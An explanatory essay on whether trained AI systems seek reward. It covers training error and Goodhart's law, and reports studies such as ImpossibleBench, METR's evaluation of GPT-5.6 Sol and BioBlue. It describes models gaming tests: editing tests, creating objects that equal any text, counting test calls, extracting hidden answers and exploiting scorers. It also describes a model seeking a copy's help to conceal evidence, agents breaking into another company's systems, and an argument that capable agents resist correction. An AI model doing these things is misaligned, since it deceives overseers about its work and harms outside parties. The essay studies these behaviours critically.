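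Turner argued that training for high reward does not specifically select for systems that seek reward, because it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies the reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in sight, then an agent that seeks red objects scores as well as one that seeks reward. He added that evolution selected for reproductive success without producing animals that pursue reproductive success itself.

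This reply shows that training on reward doesn't necessarily produce reward-seeking. Reward-seeking could still be likely, since it is one of the policies that score well. Turner later restricted the essay to policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the environment, such as REINFORCE. In 2025 he also conceded that he had overlooked something important about language models, which learn about rewards from text before reinforcement learning begins. Training may therefore strengthen reasoning about reward that is already there.

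### When systems do seek reward

Some systems are designed to seek high reward. One is a program that keeps the highest-scoring of 100 responses from a language model. Another is AIXI, a theoretical agent that chooses every action to maximise expected reward.

Training could lead other systems to seek reward. This is more likely if they can observe or predict the reward, and if their tasks vary so much that reward is the main thing the tasks have in common. Thorough exploration also matters. The classical guarantees that a learner will find the best policy typically require it to try every action in every situation repeatedly. Turner pointed out that in the real world such a learner would probably destroy itself first, so those guarantees are weak evidence of what a practical system will learn.

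Much theoretical work nevertheless assumes that a trained model has found the best policy for its reward. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) makes this assumption to explain why language models behave erratically. When two actions are nearly tied, a small change in reward can reverse which is best, making the optimal policy jump. Similarly, a model rewarded only for correct final answers has no incentive to reason soundly on the way. Xu proves that adding a bonus for randomness removes the jumps. But a real network need not jump so readily even without the bonus. The first slot-machine network hardly reacted to a complete reversal of the payoffs.

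### Training error

A system may also simply fall short of its objective. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) calls the belief that training produces a model that fully satisfies its objective the Objective Satisfaction Assumption, and argues that three kinds of error make it false in practice.

Suppose a network is trained to recognise insects in photographs. The best possible classifier would misclassify 2 per cent of all possible photographs, and the best network of the chosen size would misclassify 3 per cent. The network of that size that best fits the training photographs misclassifies 5 per cent of all possible photographs, because the training photographs aren't perfectly representative. Training ends before it finds that network, and produces one that misclassifies 6 per cent.

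| Source of error | Cause | Size in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation | The network can't represent the best classifier | 1 point |
| Estimation | The training data are limited | 2 points |
| Optimisation | Training doesn't find the best fit to the data | 1 point |

(Maier and colleagues state that none of the three can be negative. The last one can be, since stopping early sometimes gives a network that does better on new photographs than the best fit to the old ones. The total still can't be negative.)

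Maier and colleagues consider estimation error the most consequential, because it changes what the network learns to do. If most insects in the training photographs are sitting on leaves, the network may learn to detect leaves instead. It will do well on similar photographs but fail when an insect is on a kitchen table. An agent could learn the wrong goal in the same way, even from a perfectly written reward.

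### Does this weaken the argument or move it?

A proof that maximising a reward would be disastrous doesn't apply to a system that doesn't maximise that reward. Maier and colleagues nevertheless think that training error makes the danger worse. The reward differs from what the developer intends, and what the trained system pursues differs from the reward, so Goodhart's law can operate at both steps. They argue that stronger optimisation will plausibly make the result worse and worse, and that capable agents will then resist correction, because staying in operation helps with almost any goal.

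The gap between the reward and the learned goal doesn't always add to the gap between the true objective and the reward. Suppose a coding model earns reward for passing tests, and during training only sound code passes. The model might learn the goal of writing sound code rather than passing tests, which would be closer to the true objective than the reward is. It could just as well learn a goal worse than either. Training error therefore makes an exact match with the true objective very unlikely, but it doesn't determine how large the mismatch is.

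It also makes premises 2 and 3 less certain. The first slot-machine network has learned a habit, and no outcome guides its choice. A system that doesn't maximise its reward may not maximise anything else either. Anyone arguing for catastrophe therefore has to make the argument again about whatever the system learned, with evidence that the system has a goal about outcomes and pursues it hard.

Maier and colleagues start from El-Mhamdi and Hoang's result that strong selection can do harm when errors are heavy-tailed, and apply it to training, which selects networks with high scores. They reason that nobody can measure the gap between the score and the developer's true goal, and that the gap can grow in so many directions that a heavy tail is a plausible default. But the lack of a measurement isn't evidence that the tail is heavy, and Kwa and co-authors found mostly light tails in the two reward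 models they examined. The argument also concerns an algorithm that selects networks, whereas an argument about resistance to correction needs a network that selects outcomes.

Their remedy is to limit optimisation, for example by stopping training early or using a smaller model. Both measures increase, by design, the errors that make the Objective Satisfaction Assumption false. So by their account, falling short of the objective can be either protective or dangerous, depending on which error causes it.

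### Objectives in training and models in use

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* says in its abstract that its results apply to "any objective produced by modern industrial AI development pipelines". But in their conclusion, Marklund and colleagues add that developers often train systems by reinforcement learning with early stopping and then deploy them with frozen parameters, and that these deployed systems aren't explicitly optimising an outcome-scoring objective.

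The two statements are compatible, because the first is about objectives and the second is about systems. A reward model from an industrial pipeline might well lead to catastrophe if a perfectly informed agent maximised it. Marklund and colleagues leave to future work whether a frozen language model resembles that agent. Even as a statement about objectives, "any" is too broad. Developers first train language models to imitate human text, and imitation is an action-scoring objective, which the theorems don't cover.

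The agent in their theorems learns its environment before it optimises the reward. For a frozen model, the reward influences the parameters first, during training. The model then enters an environment that may be new to it, where no procedure compares its options by that reward.

But a model's behaviour can still change after its parameters are frozen. The second slot-machine network kept tracking payoffs after training ended, and a frozen language model can read about a score in its instructions and work out how to raise it. If a frozen model plans towards outcomes, the theorem on how much information a safe goal needs could apply to its learned goal. It would apply less directly, though, because a goal learned in a realistic environment may already reflect which outcomes are attainable there.

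### Tests that no honest solution can pass

Experiments can show whether frozen models pursue a score at the expense of what people asked for. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gives models programming tasks whose tests contradict the written specification. For example, a test might expect 5 from a function that should return 4. In another version, the tests require both answers at once. The researchers told the models that the specification took priority, and they counted every pass as cheating because a solution could pass only by violating that instruction.

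They adapted 349 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, and 103 harder but more self-contained ones from LiveCodeBench. They made both versions of each task. The models could see and edit the tests, and could submit up to 10 times with feedback. The strict prompt told them to stop and explain if a test was wrong, and never to change the tests. These are the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.

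| Tasks | Conditions | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, one wrong test | Strict prompt | 76% |
| SWE-bench, contradictory tests | Looser prompt | 66% |
| SWE-bench, contradictory tests | Strict prompt | 54% |
| SWE-bench, contradictory tests | Strict prompt, with an option to hand over to a person | 9% |
| LiveCodeBench, one wrong test | Strict prompt | 2.9% |
| LiveCodeBench, contradictory tests | Loose prompt | 92% |
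| LiveCodeBench, contradictory tests | Strict prompt | 1% |

Some models edited the tests, while others found ways to pass without changing them. GPT-5 created an object that counted as equal to any text, so two contradictory checks both passed. Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote code that counted how many times a test had called it and gave a different answer the second time.

Zhong and colleagues report that more capable models generally cheated more, although Anthropic's newer models cheated less than its older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating almost to zero, but the models then did worse on the ordinary versions of the tasks. Other language models used as monitors caught 86 to 89 per cent of the cheating on LiveCodeBench but only 42 to 65 per cent on SWE-bench. Some of the cheating they missed came with a plausible excuse, such as a need to support older software,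 and it isn't clear whether the monitored model had invented the excuse or misunderstood the task.

The results are good evidence that frozen models can pursue a visible score against explicit instructions, but poor evidence that they pursue their training reward, or any score, above everything else. A system whose only goal was to pass the tests would gain nothing by handing the task to a person, yet GPT-5 usually stopped cheating once it had that option. The option made much less difference for Claude Opus 4.1. The wording of the prompt also affected cheating, which it would not do if passing the tests were the only goal. The loosest prompt asked the model to pass all the tests, so some of the "cheating" under that prompt was an attempt to follow an instruction that contradicted another one.

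Under Turner's distinction, a model that hard-codes an answer finds an unintended way to complete the task as scored, while a model that rewrote its own reward function would be closer to seeking reward for its own sake. Zhong and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Denison and co-authors in which models trained on simple exploitable tasks sometimes rewrote their reward function. This shows that the behaviour is possible, but not that it was the models' main goal.

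All the cheating in *ImpossibleBench* took place in isolated test environments, and the worst result was bad code. The results don't show whether a model would cheat in the same way if the harm to people were large and obvious.

### A measurement that depends on how cheating counts

Cheating can also make a model's capabilities hard to measure. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the 50 per cent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

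METR counted the model as cheating when it improved its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task ruled out. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. On another, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software setup.

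| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. Discarding the attempts leaves no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, so it doesn't solve the problem. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

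This is Goodhart's law in the evaluation itself, since a high pass rate no longer shows that the model can do the work. The model's aim is less clear. Exploits may have earned reward during training and become a habit, or the model may have worked out each time what would pass the scorer. METR observed the model reasoning a good deal about the evaluation environment, which fits the second explanation but doesn't exclude the first. METR also warns that the prompts and exact task wording can affect how often a model cheats.

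METR didn't conclude that the model posed a catastrophic risk. From other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, it judged that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals and couldn't fully automate AI research. It regards limited capability as a more important safeguard than good behaviour for current models. It even took some reassurance from the cheating, because OpenAI had noticed and reported misbehaviour, including attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. (OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication, but METR says that this didn't change its conclusions.)

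Pursuing a score can also harm outsiders. In August 2026, METR reported that OpenAI agents that had broken into another company's systems in July seemed to be trying mainly to learn how their evaluation's scorer worked.

### Models that overshoot a bounded target

A different failure appears when the score itself rewards moderation. *BioBlue* (2025) tested language models on long-running tasks modelled on biology and economics. Some tasks require homeostasis, which means keeping a quantity near a target, where too much is as bad as too little. Others require balancing several goals with diminishing returns. After each action, the model receives a text report of its reward.

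Suppose the reward for having x units of food is 100 − (x − 10)². Ten units earn 100, 11 earn 99 and 20 earn nothing. A system that maximised this reward would stop at 10. The models in the study often began well, but over long runs some drifted towards increasing a single quantity without limit, especially when they had several goals to balance. This happened long before they ran out of room for new text, and their mistakes followed patterns.

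A model that overshoots in this way gets less reward and can read that it does, so it isn't pursuing the stated score. It behaves more like the first slot-machine network, which kept making its old choice after that choice had stopped earning reward. The model may have learned during training that more is usually better, or it may be continuing the pattern of its own earlier actions. *BioBlue* describes the models' effective objective as shifting gradually towards unbounded maximisation of a single measure, but the behaviour alone can't show whether their objective has changed or they are repeating a habit.

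The difference matters for the catastrophe argument because a system that had acquired an unbounded goal would look for better ways to pursue it and protect its ability to do so, whereas a system stuck in a habit would repeat the same action even when it stopped working. The tasks were simulated, but they show that giving a language model a bounded target doesn't guarantee bounded behaviour.
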